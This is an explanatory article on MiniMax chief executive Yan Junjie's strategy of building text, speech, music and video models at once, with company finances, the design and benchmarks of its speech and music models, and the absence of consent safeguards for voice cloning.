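# Yan Junjie's full-modality strategy at MiniMax: speech, music and multimodal models

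## The case for building every modality at once, 2021 to 2025

MiniMax is a Shanghai company that develops artificial intelligence models for text, speech, music, images and video, and sells access to them through its own apps and a developer platform. Yan Junjie founded it in December 2021 and is its chairman, chief executive and chief technology officer. He earned a degree in mathematics at Southeast University in 2010 and a doctorate in artificial intelligence at the Chinese Academy of Sciences in 2015. He spent more than six years at SenseTime, a computer vision company, where he became a vice president and deputy head of the research institute. According to MiniMax's *Management Team* page, he has published about 200 papers.

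Yan had MiniMax work on all the main kinds of model in parallel, which few start-ups try to do. The policy is known in Chinese as *quan motai*, or "full modality". Yan's stated goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can match people across all intellectual work, and he believes such a machine must handle many kinds of signal.

### Some terms

A modality is a kind of signal that a model handles, such as text, speech, music, images or video. Researchers call it "understanding" when a model takes in a modality, as a chatbot does when it answers a question about a photograph, and "generation" when a model produces one. Many models that can describe images cannot generate them.

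Language models break text into tokens, short fragments numbered in a fixed list, and engineers can turn sound and images into tokens in much the same way. An autoregressive model generates one token at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution that depends on the tokens before it. The probability of a whole sequence is the product p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) and so on.

Diffusion and flow matching both start with random noise and turn it into a sound or an image in a series of steps. A diffusion model learns to remove a little noise at each step, while a flow-matching model learns the direction and speed to move each value from noise to the finished result. Language models are mostly autoregressive and video models mostly use diffusion or something close to it, so a company that wants to build every modality has to master more than one method.

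### Text first, then sound and video

MiniMax released its first language model, abab 1, in April 2022. The Chinese journalist 范 (2026) notes in *MiniMax靠什么实现AGI？* that this was seven months before ChatGPT. The newsletter Turing Post reports that before early 2023 the company was also experimenting with speech and with linking images to text, though it published none of these experiments.

In 2023 MiniMax put more than 80% of its computing power into mixture-of-experts models, according to KrASIA (2025). That left less than a fifth for everything else, including speech and video. Mixture-of-experts models are language models that save computation by using only part of the network for each token. According to Turing Post, early attempts to build them failed repeatedly, and the team had something usable only late that year.

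At its first partner day, on 31 August 2024, MiniMax released its first video model, abab-video-1, and a music model, abab-music-1, and updated its speech model, abab-speech-1. In its account of the day, MiniMax also promised a multimodal model, abab 7, within weeks.

Four more models followed in ten days in January 2025:

| Date | Model | Takes in | Puts out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 January | S2V-01 | Text and a reference image | Video |
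| 15 January | MiniMax-Text-01 | Text | Text |
| 15 January | MiniMax-VL-01 | Images and text | Text |
| 20 January | T2A-01 | Text | Speech |

MiniMax-Text-01 had 456 billion parameters and accepted up to four million tokens of input. The company published model weights for download for the first time with this model and MiniMax-VL-01. The January set covered text, images, video and speech through separate models. MiniMax-VL-01 could interpret images but not generate them, and T2A-01 could read text aloud but not discuss it. At this stage "full modality" described the company's range of products and research groups rather than any single model.

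### What Yan said at the time, and what he said later

Yan's remarks from this period are less detailed than his later explanations. At the partner day, he named three problems for the models to overcome: too many errors, limits on the length of input and output, and the lack of multimodal ability (Sun, 2024, *MiniMax Unveils Its First AI HD Video Generation Model*). In January 2025, when an interviewer asked which technical milestone of the past year had pleased him most, he picked the company's more efficient computing infrastructure and its progress in multimodal technology, KrASIA reported. These remarks show that multimodality was a priority, but they don't explain why a company of a few hundred people should pursue every modality at once.

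Yan gave most of his reasons for the strategy in hindsight, in a conversation with the entrepreneur Luo Yonghao, an interview with the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* in January 2026, and a call with investors that March. MiniMax listed its shares in Hong Kong on 9 January 2026, and a founder talking to shareholders has an incentive to present early choices as foresight.

Turing Post, drawing on the Luo conversation, begins the founding story in 2014, when Yan was an intern working on speech recognition at the search company Baidu. He saw accuracy climb smoothly as the team added data and graphics processors. In 2019 OpenAI's system for the video game Dota 2 beat the world's best professional players, and a year later OpenAI published GPT-3. These are all examples of the benefits of scale, in speech, a game and text respectively, and none involves combining them. They explain why Yan might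 expect scaling to work on every kind of signal, which is a good reason to try several modalities but a weaker reason to think that intelligence requires them.

The plan seems to be old. Zhou Yucong, who leads work on visual models, joined as a visual model researcher in March 2022, a month before the first language model came out.

### General intelligence by definition

On the March 2026 call, Yan said that MiniMax had believed since its first day that AGI must include multimodal input and output. (Futu's *MINIMAX Full-Year 2025 Earnings Live Broadcast*, a machine-made transcript, has "dynamic" where he evidently said "multimodal".) Mars Xue, a MiniMax vice president, told a forum in Shanghai that the company had defined AGI from day one as an agent that can pass a generalised Turing test (Xue, 2026). In Turing's original test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and tries to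 tell it from a person. The generalised test would cover everything people use to communicate, so presumably the judge could also talk to the machine, show it things and ask it for pictures. Xue added that Yan's nickname at work, IO, means input and output, but Turing Post traces it to a character in Dota 2.

If that is what AGI means, the claim is true by definition, because a machine that cannot hear or draw would not qualify. But MiniMax has also used a different definition. In its draft prospectus of December 2025, the company described its aim as AI that performs the full range of human intellectual tasks, from learning and reasoning to planning. A system could make considerable progress towards that aim with text alone, and KrASIA noted that some researchers think language models may reach AGI by themselves.

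Understanding a modality and generating it also need separate arguments. 范 describes how OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reads the pixels on a screen and operates software with a mouse and keyboard. Such a model obviously needs to understand images, but it is much less clear what it would gain from being able to compose songs.

A company could meet Yan's definition by building a strong language model first and adding sight and hearing later, so the definition alone does not justify building every modality at once.

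### Years of data, methods and staff

Yan's case for building every modality at once is an engineering argument. He told investors in March 2026 that each modality takes a long time to build up, beginning with data, then methods, and finally people with the right skills. A company that puts this work off will have to do it before it can start merging its models. Yan said that only three companies in China ranked fairly near the top in every modality, and that MiniMax was the only start-up among them. He also said that its teams keep costs down by reusing one another's experience and infrastructure.

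In the *Global Times* interview, *MiniMax稀宇科技创始人闫俊杰接受《环球时报》独家专访*, by 杨, Yan said the gap between China and the United States was smaller in multimodal AI than in text because OpenAI had had less time to accumulate multimodal experience. He said OpenAI began its text research around 2018 and its multimodal research around 2021. This reasoning treats a late start as a lasting handicap, which it would be only if the know-how were hard to hire or copy and newcomers needed about as many years as the pioneers did.

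Text is a difficult case for this argument. By Yan's dates, MiniMax started about four years behind OpenAI. Yet in December 2025 he told a visiting investor, Lawrence Burns, that the best Chinese models had reached about 95% of the performance of the best American ones at a tenth of the cost, according to 字母榜's *闫俊杰最新访谈* (2026). If he was right, Chinese developers had closed most of the gap in text despite starting late. Yan would probably reply that the last 5% may prove harder than the first 95%, as he said in a podcast interview in November 2026. Long experience may indeed matter most in building the most advanced models. But MiniMax started early in text by Chinese standards, and 范 concluded in September 2026 that it had not gained a decisive lead from this in text or any other modality.

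The first video model can support either side. Yan acknowledged in August 2024 that it had arrived a few months after competitors such as the American company Runway. He blamed the difficulty of training on complex video data, which his team had eased by compressing the data more. Pandaily's *MiniMax Releases Its First Text-to-Video Model* reports that he also told reporters MiniMax's internal scores placed the model ahead of Runway's. If those scores are accurate, a late release can catch up fast. But the model can also support the case for starting early, because MiniMax had employed a visual model researcher for more than two years.

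Starting early on every modality was perhaps a form of insurance. If merging modalities makes models more intelligent, as Yan also believes, the early start could be very valuable, and making it in 2022 was reasonable. That does not mean it was necessary, because a better-funded competitor might still reach the same position later.

### Reaching more people

Yan also ties modalities to the people who use them. In an undated remark that Turing Post quotes, he says, "AGI must serve ordinary people, including the elderly and children," and adds that general intelligence needs language, images, audio and video. A child who cannot yet read can still talk to a machine, and someone who would never use a coding tool may enjoy making a video.

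MiniMax certainly found users for more than text. At the partner day it reported that its models produced 20 million images and 70,000 hours of speech a day. (Its figure for text, 300 trillion tokens a day, looks like a slip. Sun reported three trillion. Spread over the three billion daily interactions that MiniMax also reported, that comes to 1,000 tokens each, where the larger number would need 100,000.)

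Sales figures are a better guide, and the draft prospectus has them by product for the first nine months of 2025:

| Product | Main use | Revenue ($ million) | Average monthly users (million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie and Xingye | Chat with virtual characters | 18.8 | 20.1 |
| Hailuo AI | Images and video | 17.5 | 5.6 |
| MiniMax Audio | Speech | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| MiniMax | AI agent for office work, research and coding | 0.8 | 1.4 |

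Hailuo AI, MiniMax's visual generation app, earned about 23 times as much as the agent app, the company's most text-centred product. The speech app stayed small. Talkie and Xingye are harder to interpret because MiniMax describes them as multimodal entertainment, and it is unclear from the totals which modality attracted users.

This justifies the strategy only if MiniMax also needed to build the models itself. An app maker can rent a speech or video model from another company. MiniMax's own developer platform serves such customers, and about 2,500 of them spent $50 or more there in those nine months.

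In a more ambitious version of the argument, users make the models better. MiniMax wrote in August 2024 that its users' participation and feedback lead to better intelligence. By January 2025 Yan was calling the idea that more users mean faster improvement a "massive misconception" of the Chinese industry. Yet in the remark that Turing Post quotes, he maintains that consumer apps supply the "diverse, messy, creative data" that a general model needs. These positions are consistent if what matters is the variety of the data rather than the number of users. To establish that, someone would have to compare similar models trained on varied consumer data and on narrower data.

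### What it cost

MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 415 full-time employees at the end of 2025 and puts their pay for the year at $84.3 million, including shares. The draft prospectus puts the research and development team at around 300 people, in groups for text, visual models, audio, computing infrastructure and products.

| $ million | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
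| Revenue | 0 | 3.5 | 30.5 | 79.0 |
| Research and development | 10.6 | 70.0 | 189.0 | 252.8 |
| Adjusted net loss | 12.2 | 89.1 | 244.2 | 250.9 |

MiniMax spent about $522 million on research and development over the four years, and cloud computing for training was the main expense. Its adjusted losses totaled about $596 million, which excludes share-based pay, listing expenses and changes in the book value of certain financial liabilities, chiefly preferred shares. With those included, the company lost $1.87 billion in 2025, but $1.59 billion of that came from a rise in the value of investors' preferred shares, which cost it no cash.

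MiniMax spent about $400 million in 2025, counting cost of sales, marketing, administration and research. Its revenue was $79.0 million, of which $53.1 million (67%) came from consumer products and $26.0 million from the developer platform and other business services. It ended the year with $1.05 billion in cash, enough to continue at that rate for some time.

Video also brought legal risk. In September 2025, Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery sued MiniMax over Hailuo AI videos and images that depicted their characters. MiniMax estimated damages of up to $75 million, nearly a year's revenue, but said the claims were without merit.

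Yan told investors in March 2026 that working on every modality had not cost much by the standards of other start-ups, and had cost far less than the technology giants were spending. That may well be true, but it is harder to compare MiniMax with what it would have been if it had built only language models. Its research spending totals combine all the modalities, so they don't show how much speech, music and video added to the cost, or how much better the language models might have been with that money and those people.

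## The speech models, from T2A-01 and Speech-01 to Speech 2.8

MiniMax's speech models turn text into spoken audio, in a stock voice or an imitation of a particular person's. They compete with those of specialists such as ElevenLabs, an American company best known for synthetic voices, so speech is a fairly direct test of whether a company working on every modality can keep up with one that focuses on speech.

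### Names and releases

"T2A" stands for text-to-audio. In one announcement, MiniMax uses both "T2A-01-HD" and "Speech-01-hd" for the same model. The Speech-01 name is slightly older, since it appears in a reseller's blog post from December 2024, AI/ML API's *MiniMax Audio* (2024). TestingCatalog reproduces a post of 15 January 2025 that announced T2A-01-HD, five days before the release date of the T2A-01 series. MiniMax then settled on "Speech". Each generation has an HD version for the best sound and a Turbo version for speed.

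| Model | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| T2A-01 / Speech-01 | January 2025 | 17 languages, cloning from ten seconds of audio, control of emotion |
| Speech-02 | 2 April 2025 | More than 30 languages, more natural rhythm |
| Speech 2.5 | 6 August 2025 | More than 40 languages, clones that keep the speaker's accent |
| Speech 2.6 | 29 October 2025 | Faster response, correct reading of numbers and addresses |
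| Speech 2.8 | 23 January 2026 | Laughs and breaths on request, less background noise |

The dates from Speech-02 on come from *Models*, MiniMax's running list of releases. Other company pages give slightly different dates. For example, the Speech 2.5 announcement places Speech-02 in May.

Speech 2.6 was mainly for voice agents, programs that talk to customers by phone or through an app. MiniMax reported a delay of under 250 milliseconds. The model could read "$1,234.56" or an email address aloud correctly, while older systems needed another program to spell them out first. Speech 2.8 lets a writer add sounds to the recording by typing "(chuckle)" or "(breath)" in the text. MiniMax (2026) also reported fixing a fault that made voices slip into the wrong accent when they switched between Mandarin and Japanese.

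Speech 2.8 was still MiniMax's newest speech model in late November 2026. The company had released five generations in about a year, but then released none for ten months while it brought out new language, music, video and image models.

### How the model works

*MiniMax-Speech*, a technical paper from May 2025, describes the system MiniMax sells as Speech-02. The system uses different networks to determine what sounds to make and in whose voice, and then to produce audio detailed enough to pass for a recording.

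The system first breaks the text into tokens, as a language model does. Its audio tokens come from a separate network that learned to compress recordings into a sequence of numbers from a codebook. Each second of speech takes 25 audio tokens, so each token covers 40 milliseconds, often less than the length of a single vowel.

A second input is a recording of the voice to imitate. A network called the speaker encoder converts this recording, whatever its length, into a fixed-size vector, a list of numbers that describes the voice. Many earlier systems used an encoder that other researchers had trained to recognise speakers. MiniMax trained its encoder together with the rest of the speech generator, so the encoder learned to keep the information that helps produce a voice, which may differ from the information that helps tell speakers apart. It also learned from all the languages in the training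 data.

An autoregressive Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, then generates the audio tokens. Each token depends on the text, the speaker vector and the audio tokens before it. The tokens determine the pronunciation, the pauses and much of the intonation. No separate rule sets how long each syllable lasts.

Audio tokens are too coarse to play directly, so a flow-matching model uses them, along with information about the voice, to turn random noise into a finer description of the sound. MiniMax uses a description learned by another network, Flow-VAE. Many other speech systems use a spectrogram, which shows how much energy the sound has at each frequency over time.

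A variational autoencoder, or VAE, has an encoder that compresses audio into a code *z* and a decoder that rebuilds the audio from it. Training rewards accurate rebuilding but also penalises codes that stray from a standard bell curve, because a second model can more easily learn to generate codes that follow a simple distribution. But a heavy penalty can remove detail that the decoder needs to rebuild the audio accurately.

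Flow-VAE eases this conflict by placing an invertible network *f* between the code and the bell curve. The penalty then compares the codes with the distribution

p(z) = N(f(z); 0, I) · |det ∂f/∂z|

where *N* is the standard bell curve in many dimensions and the determinant accounts for how much *f* stretches or squeezes the space around each code. In a plain VAE, *f* leaves *z* unchanged. With a learned *f*, the codes can have a more complicated shape and still correspond exactly to something simple. The flow-matching model generates these codes and the Flow-VAE decoder converts them into sound.

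### One sentence, ten seconds long

Suppose a publisher wants an Italian actor's voice to read an English sentence of about 25 words, and has a short recording of the actor speaking Italian. The speaker encoder turns the recording into a vector. The Transformer takes the vector and the English text and generates audio tokens one at a time. At 25 tokens a second, a ten-second reading takes 250 tokens.

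At 24,000 samples a second, a common rate for speech, the finished file would contain 240,000 samples, or 960 for every audio token. The flow-matching model and the decoder have to supply that detail, so the Transformer can set how the sentence is read by predicting 250 tokens rather than 240,000 samples.

### Cloning without a transcript

The publisher did not have to transcribe what the actor said in Italian. *MiniMax-Speech* calls this zero-shot cloning because the model receives a recording but no example of how text and speech go together in that voice. In one-shot cloning, the model also receives a recording with its transcript and continues from that example. A ten-second example would add 250 audio tokens to the Transformer's context. Other researchers often call both methods zero-shot, which makes published results easy to misread.

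A transcript of the voice sample can make cloning across languages harder. In one-shot cloning, a model given Italian speech and its transcript would have to continue in English, so Italian rhythm and pronunciation could easily carry over. The speaker vector ideally encodes the sound of the voice without the words or the language. It also removes the need to run speech recognition on the sample, which can introduce mistakes, especially in languages that recognisers handle badly.

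When the researchers cloned Chinese speakers' voices to read other languages, zero-shot cloning produced fewer word errors than one-shot cloning in every language they tested. But one-shot cloning usually gives a closer match, because the example shows the model how the person speaks as well as what the voice sounds like.

### Tests of accuracy and likeness

Most of the paper's tests use two measures. For word error rate, a speech recogniser transcribes the generated audio and a program compares the result with the original text:

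word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words in the original

To measure speaker similarity, a separate network converts the reference recording and the generated speech into vectors, and the score is based on the angle between them. A score of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. Neither measure requires a human listener.

The researchers compared their model with ByteDance's Seed-TTS and Alibaba's CosyVoice 2 on Seed-TTS-eval, a public test with about 2,000 samples in Chinese and 1,000 in English.

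| System | Chinese errors (%) | Chinese similarity | English errors (%) | English similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real recordings | 1.25 | 0.750 | 2.14 | 0.730 |
| Seed-TTS, one-shot | 1.12 | 0.796 | 2.25 | 0.762 |
| CosyVoice 2, one-shot | 1.45 | 0.748 | 2.57 | 0.652 |
| MiniMax, zero-shot | 0.83 | 0.783 | 1.65 | 0.692 |
| MiniMax, one-shot | 0.99 | 0.799 | 1.90 | 0.738 |

MiniMax's model had the lowest word error rate in both Chinese and English. Its rate was even lower than that of the real recordings, because people mumble and record themselves in noisy rooms, while a recogniser transcribes clean synthetic speech more accurately. The model did less well on likeness, scoring only 0.003 above Seed-TTS in Chinese and below it in English.

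In its launch announcement, *Speech-02-series* (2025), MiniMax promised "99% vocal similarity" from ten seconds of audio but did not explain how it had measured this. The figure cannot refer to the similarity score in the paper, where even two real recordings of the same person averaged about 0.75.

For other languages, MiniMax built its own test of 24 languages, with 100 sentences and two reference speakers, a man and a woman, in each. It compared its model with ElevenLabs' Multilingual v2. MiniMax had the higher speaker similarity in all 24 languages, but ElevenLabs made fewer word errors in 13 of them. A few languages show the range:

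| Language | MiniMax errors (%) | ElevenLabs errors (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | 0.9 | 73.4 |
| Thai | 2.7 | 73.9 |
| Chinese | 2.3 | 16.0 |
| English | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| German | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| Czech | 3.9 | 2.1 |

ElevenLabs did not list Vietnamese or Thai among the languages that Multilingual v2 supported, so the very large gaps in those languages mostly reflect that lack of support. An average over all the languages would overstate MiniMax's advantage for the same reason. MiniMax had a real lead in Chinese and Japanese, while ElevenLabs was more accurate in most of the European languages. With two speakers per language, small differences could easily come from the choice of voices.

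The researchers also changed one part of the system at a time. When they replaced their speaker encoder with one already trained to recognise speakers, word errors rose. When they removed the encoder and relied on a recording with its transcript, the words stayed accurate but the voice was a poorer match. Flow-VAE rebuilt recordings more faithfully than a plain VAE. These experiments support the design but don't show how much of MiniMax's lead in accuracy came from it and how much from the training data.

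### Emotions, invented voices and professional clones

Because the speaker vector is separate from the text, MiniMax could add features without retraining the main model.

The researchers controlled emotion with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a model's weights fixed and trains a small correction to them. If *W* is a table of weights, LoRA uses *W + BA*, where *B* and *A* are two much thinner tables. A 1,000 by 1,000 table has a million weights, but a correction of rank 8 needs only 16,000. MiniMax trained a correction for each emotion, so the same cloned voice can sound angry or sad. Speech 2.6 used a similar method in a feature called Fluent LoRA, which makes a clone speak fluently even if the recorded speaker hesitates or has a strong foreign accent.

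A user can also describe a voice in words, and a small additional model predicts a matching speaker vector, so the voice doesn't have to belong to a real person. MiniMax added this feature, called Voice Design, to Speech-02 in June 2025, according to TMTPOST's *MiniMax Unveils Voice Design Feature for Speech Model Update*.

For professional cloning, a customer supplies more recordings of one speaker. MiniMax starts with the vector from the speaker encoder and adjusts it until the model reproduces those recordings as well as possible, without changing the model. Since each clone is only a vector, one copy of the model can serve thousands of voices.

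### Is MiniMax first in audio?

In August 2025, MiniMax (2025) called Speech-02 its "#1-ranked" model. The ranking came from the Speech Arena, run by Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models. Listeners hear two recordings of the same text without knowing which models made them, and choose the one that sounds more natural. According to Artificial Analysis' *Text to Speech Benchmarking Methodology*, a statistical model converts these votes into scores. On the usual Elo scale, also used in chess, a model that leads another by *d* points should win a share of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of their comparisons.

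Speech-02-HD held first place in May 2025, by 1,153 points to 1,151. A two-point lead means winning about 50.3% of the time and was well within the margin of error, so MiniMax could fairly claim to be level with the best.

It did not keep that position. The American company Inworld was first on 7 November 2025, as its partner Modular (2025) announced, and Alibaba took the lead on 3 June 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *Fun-Realtime-TTS* (2026). By the beginning of August, Artificial Analysis' *Speech Arena Leaderboard* had Speech 2.8 HD in 11th place:

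| Place | Model | Score | Price per million characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Simba 3.2 (Speechify) | 1,229 | $10.00 |
| 2 | Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS-Plus (Alibaba) | 1,227 | $27.60 |
| 3 | Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS (Google) | 1,212 | $18.30 |
| 10 | Eleven v3 (ElevenLabs) | 1,173 | $100.00 |
| 11 | Speech 2.8 HD (MiniMax) | 1,172 | $100.00 |
| 24 | Speech-02-HD (MiniMax) | 1,109 | $100.00 |
| 45 | T2A-01-HD (MiniMax) | 1,061 | $50.00 |

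MiniMax's speech models kept improving, and Speech 2.8 HD should beat T2A-01-HD in about 65% of comparisons. But competitors improved faster, and Simba 3.2 should beat Speech 2.8 HD about 58% of the time. Nine of the ten models ahead of MiniMax's were also cheaper, which weakens its August 2025 claim to be the most cost-effective choice.

The arena covers British and American English and uses each company's stock voices, so it does not measure two of MiniMax's strengths, cloning and Asian languages. Vapi, which makes software for voice agents, uses cloned voices in its blind test. In Vapi's *MiniMax Speech 2.8* (2026), the Turbo version was fourth on 26 October, after 1,067 votes, though its true rank was probably between first and seventh. Vapi used only 20 customer-support prompts, all in English, and MiniMax says Vapi is one of its customers. Vapi also measured a typical delay of 325 milliseconds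 on MiniMax's fast service, including network time.

The evidence from the second half of 2026 therefore puts MiniMax among the better speech companies but not first, even in China. In August, Alibaba was well ahead of it, and so was StepFun, which like MiniMax is a Shanghai start-up that builds models for several modalities.

### Use and consent

MiniMax's speech models had reportedly generated more than 200 million hours of audio by the end of 2025. This would have taken nearly eight years at the 70,000 hours a day the company reported in August 2024, so if the total is right, daily output must have grown several times over. The consumer speech app is small, so much of the audio probably came from business customers and the character-chat apps. MiniMax says the users of its speech models include the audio platform Ximalaya, the games company NetEase and several makers of talking toys and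 smart glasses.

MiniMax has said much less about people who do not want their voices copied. Its launch announcements, from Speech-01 to Speech 2.8, all promote voice cloning, and those for Speech-01, Speech-02 and Speech 2.8 advertise that ten seconds of audio is enough. None of them mentions the speaker's consent or explains how the company would detect an impostor. The Speech-02 announcement promises security only for the data of businesses that run the model on their own servers. *MiniMax-Speech* has no section on misuse. To demonstrate Speech 2.5, the company published a clip of "the Queen of England" introducing the product and did not mention anyone's permission. MiniMax's developer interface can add an audible marker to the end of generated speech, but this is off by default.

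The features that make the system convenient also make it easier to abuse. A fraudster could clone someone's voice from a few seconds of a social media video, without transcribing it, and then have the clone speak a language the person has never learned. One possible safeguard is to ask whoever uploads a recording to read a random sentence aloud and check that the voices match. MiniMax already has networks that could make the comparison.

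### Generalists and specialists

Yan believes that a company working on all modalities can beat specialists, and Speech-02 is his best example. In May 2025 MiniMax, which had about 400 people and was also building language, music and video models, edged ahead of every speech specialist on the leaderboard. A year later MiniMax was level with ElevenLabs, while another specialist, Speechify, was first. Alibaba and Google, two giants that build almost every kind of model, were close behind. Evidently, both specialists and companies working on many modalities can reach the top.

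Yan's engineering argument also holds only if work on the other modalities improved the speech models. This is plausible because their design combines a Transformer like those in language models with flow matching, which is common in image and video generation. A team with colleagues in both fields might learn these methods sooner. But researchers elsewhere had published both methods, and specialists could use them too. MiniMax has not compared its speech models with versions built without help from its other teams.

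MiniMax may have gone ten months without a new speech model because it was working on every modality at once. In that time it released M3, Music 3.0 and H3, a video model that generates its own sound. Work on these presumably used computing power and staff that could have gone to speech. Most of the models that overtook Speech 2.8 HD in the August ranking came out after it did.

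## The music models, from abab-music-1 to Music 3.0

MiniMax's music models turn lyrics and a style description into a finished recording, with singing and accompaniment. They compete with Suno and Udio, two American companies that specialise in music, and with models from Alibaba, Google and StepFun.

### Releases

| Model | Date | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| abab-music-1 | 31 August 2024 | MiniMax's first music model |
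| Music 1.5 | 11 September 2025 (beta in June) | Songs of up to four minutes |
| Music 2.0 | 29 October 2025 | Songs of up to five minutes, more varied singing |
| Music 2.5 | January 2026 | Control over 14 kinds of song section, more than 100 instruments |
| Music 2.5+ | March 2026 | Instrumental pieces |
| Music 2.6 | 10 April 2026 | Covers, control of tempo and key, stronger bass |
| Music 3.0 | 16 July 2026 (weights on 14 August) | New two-level design, descriptions that follow a song as it changes |

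Most of these dates come from MiniMax's list of releases. The August date comes from *MiniMax-Music3 音乐模型发布*, a report by 杨 (2026) for the Chinese news site DoNews. The length of Music 2.0's songs comes from *MiniMax Music 2.0*, a page on the site of the reseller AI/ML API.

Music 2.5 gave users more control over a song's structure. They could mark an intro, a bridge or a build-up in the lyrics and ask for particular instruments in that section. MiniMax (2026) also promised smoother slides between notes and a more natural vibrato.

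With Music 2.6, MiniMax (2026) introduced Cover, a function that extracts the melody from an uploaded recording and sets it in a new style. The company demonstrated it with "Auld Lang Syne", which is long out of copyright, but Cover also accepts recent hits. Alibaba's *Qwen-Music Technical Report* (2026) includes a test of Cover on real popular songs. Suno's models could not be tested this way because they do not accept such uploads. MiniMax was already facing the film studios' lawsuit over Hailuo AI, yet it did not mention songwriters' permission in the announcement.

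### Why a song is harder than a sentence

A spoken sentence lasts perhaps ten seconds, and listeners tolerate small changes in pace. A five-minute song at 120 beats a minute has 600 beats, all of which have to fall in time. The chorus has to return with the same tune and the same singer's voice, over instruments that still sound like the same band. The audio signal also changes far faster than the melody or rhythm. Stereo audio at 32,000 samples a second has 64,000 values per second, or 19.2 million for the whole song.

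An autoregressive model can become less coherent over a long sequence because its mistakes become part of the context for everything that follows. Typical results, according to MiniMax, are that an instrument gradually disappears from the arrangement, the mood weakens, or the requested singing style appears in only one section. A model focused on the overall plan tends to lose fine detail, while one that tracks every detail has to keep a very long sequence consistent. Music 3.0 divides the work between two language models, which is possible because of how it represents sound.

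### Residual vector quantization

The speech models use one audio token for each frame, a short stretch of sound. Music 3.0 uses eight tokens per frame, produced by residual vector quantization (RVQ).

An encoder turns the frame into a vector. Quantization replaces this vector with the nearest entry in a codebook, and the entry's number becomes the token. A single codebook would need an enormous number of entries to be precise, so RVQ uses several small codebooks in turn. The first gives a rough approximation, and each of the others approximates the remaining error.

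Suppose the frame's vector is (7.3, 2.6) and there are three codebooks with four entries each:

| Codebook | Vector to approximate | Entries | Nearest entry | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (7.3, 2.6) | (2, 2), (2, 8), (8, 2), (8, 8) | (8, 2) | (−0.7, 0.6) |
| 2 | (−0.7, 0.6) | (±1, ±1) | (−1, 1) | (0.3, −0.4) |
| 3 | (0.3, −0.4) | (±0.25, ±0.25) | (0.25, −0.25) | (0.05, −0.15) |

The three chosen entries add up to (7.25, 2.75), which is close to the original. The codebooks hold only 12 entries between them but can represent 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 different vectors.

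In Music 3.0, the first codebook has 16,384 entries and the other seven have 1,024 each. Together, these 23,552 entries can represent 2⁸⁴ vectors, or about 2 × 10²⁵. MiniMax trained the first codebook alone, so that it would capture as much of the music's structure as possible, and then trained all eight together.

The model uses 25 frames a second, according to MiniMax's model card. A five-minute song therefore has 300 × 25 = 7,500 frames and, at 8 tokens a frame, 7,500 × 8 = 60,000 tokens.

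### The global and local models

The global model, with 8 billion parameters, predicts the first token of each frame from the lyrics, the description and the frames so far. It carries the song's structure. The local model, with 0.6 billion parameters, then predicts the frame's other seven tokens in order, which add the acoustic detail. If c(t, k) is token *k* of frame *t*, the probability of a frame is

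p(c(t, 1) | text, earlier frames) × p(c(t, 2) | text, earlier frames, c(t, 1)) × … × p(c(t, 8) | text, earlier frames, c(t, 1), …, c(t, 7))

The global model supplies the first factor and the local model the other seven.

This shortens the sequence that the global model processes. A Transformer relates each token to all those before it, so a single sequence of 60,000 tokens would involve about 1.8 billion pairs. The global model takes only 7,500 steps, or about 28 million pairs, and the local model relates only the handful of tokens within each frame.

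Music 3.0 generates sound from the combined hidden states of the two models rather than from the finished tokens. Hidden states are the internal values a model uses to make its predictions, and they retain detail that is lost when the model selects one token. A flow-matching model with 2.4 billion parameters uses them to generate a compressed code, and a Flow-VAE decoder with 123 million parameters converts the code into stereo audio.

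MiniMax also changed the descriptions the model learns from. The new descriptions specify when instruments enter and leave, how the mood develops and how the singing changes, instead of giving the whole song one label. A separate tool expands a user's short request into this form. *MiniMax Music 3*, a copy of the model card posted by r3lax, warns that the model may still miss the requested tempo, key or lyrics.

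StepFun's researchers doubt that eight codebooks are the best choice. *StepAudio 3 Music Technical Report* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites Music 3.0 as an example of the approach and compares one codebook with several in StepFun's own system. Several codebooks reproduced recordings more faithfully, but StepFun's music experts found the results less musical when a language model had to predict the tokens. Feng and colleagues attribute this to errors that build up from one codebook to the next. The finding may not apply to MiniMax's model, which they did not test and which avoids part of the problem by generating sound from hidden states.

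### A language model from Alibaba

MiniMax built the global model on Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, rather than on one of its own language models. Alibaba competes with MiniMax and, as 杨 notes, is also one of its backers. MiniMax's technical article names "Qwen3.5-8B" as the base, but the model card's Qwen3-8B is probably right, since *MiniMax Music3 MLX Serve 8bit*, a conversion of the released weights for Mac computers, also lists a Qwen3 model. MiniMax first adapted the layers that read and predict tokens so that they could handle music, then trained the whole global model together with the local one, which started from random values.

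MiniMax's teams can share methods, software and computers without sharing a model, so the use of Qwen is consistent with Yan's point that they reuse one another's work. For Music 3.0, the company reused the Flow-VAE from its speech models, keeping the architecture and retraining it for music. Lessons from training language models probably helped as well, though MiniMax has given no details.

But the largest part of the system, with about 72% of its parameters, started from Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. MiniMax did not need its years of work on language models to build that part, and a music specialist could have downloaded the same model. Alibaba is a better example of a company reusing a model across modalities, since its Qwen-Music system starts from one of its own multimodal models.

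MiniMax has not explained its choice, but size may be the reason. The global model has to run 7,500 times for a five-minute song, and a model as large as MiniMax-Text-01 would have been impractical. Even with the 8-billion-parameter model, the Mac conversion needs about 44 milliseconds a frame, so the two language models would take five and a half minutes to generate a five-minute song.

Starting from a language model might also suggest that learning text helps a model learn music, which would support Yan's belief in merging. To find out how much it helps, MiniMax would have to train the same system from random values and compare the results, but it has not published such a comparison.

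### What listeners prefer

MiniMax's announcements of Music 2.5, 2.6 and 3.0 contain sample songs but no measured comparison with a competitor. Only the company's own statements support claims such as 100 instruments, or first audio within 20 seconds in Music 2.6. The numerical comparisons come from other organisations, several of which were promoting their own models.

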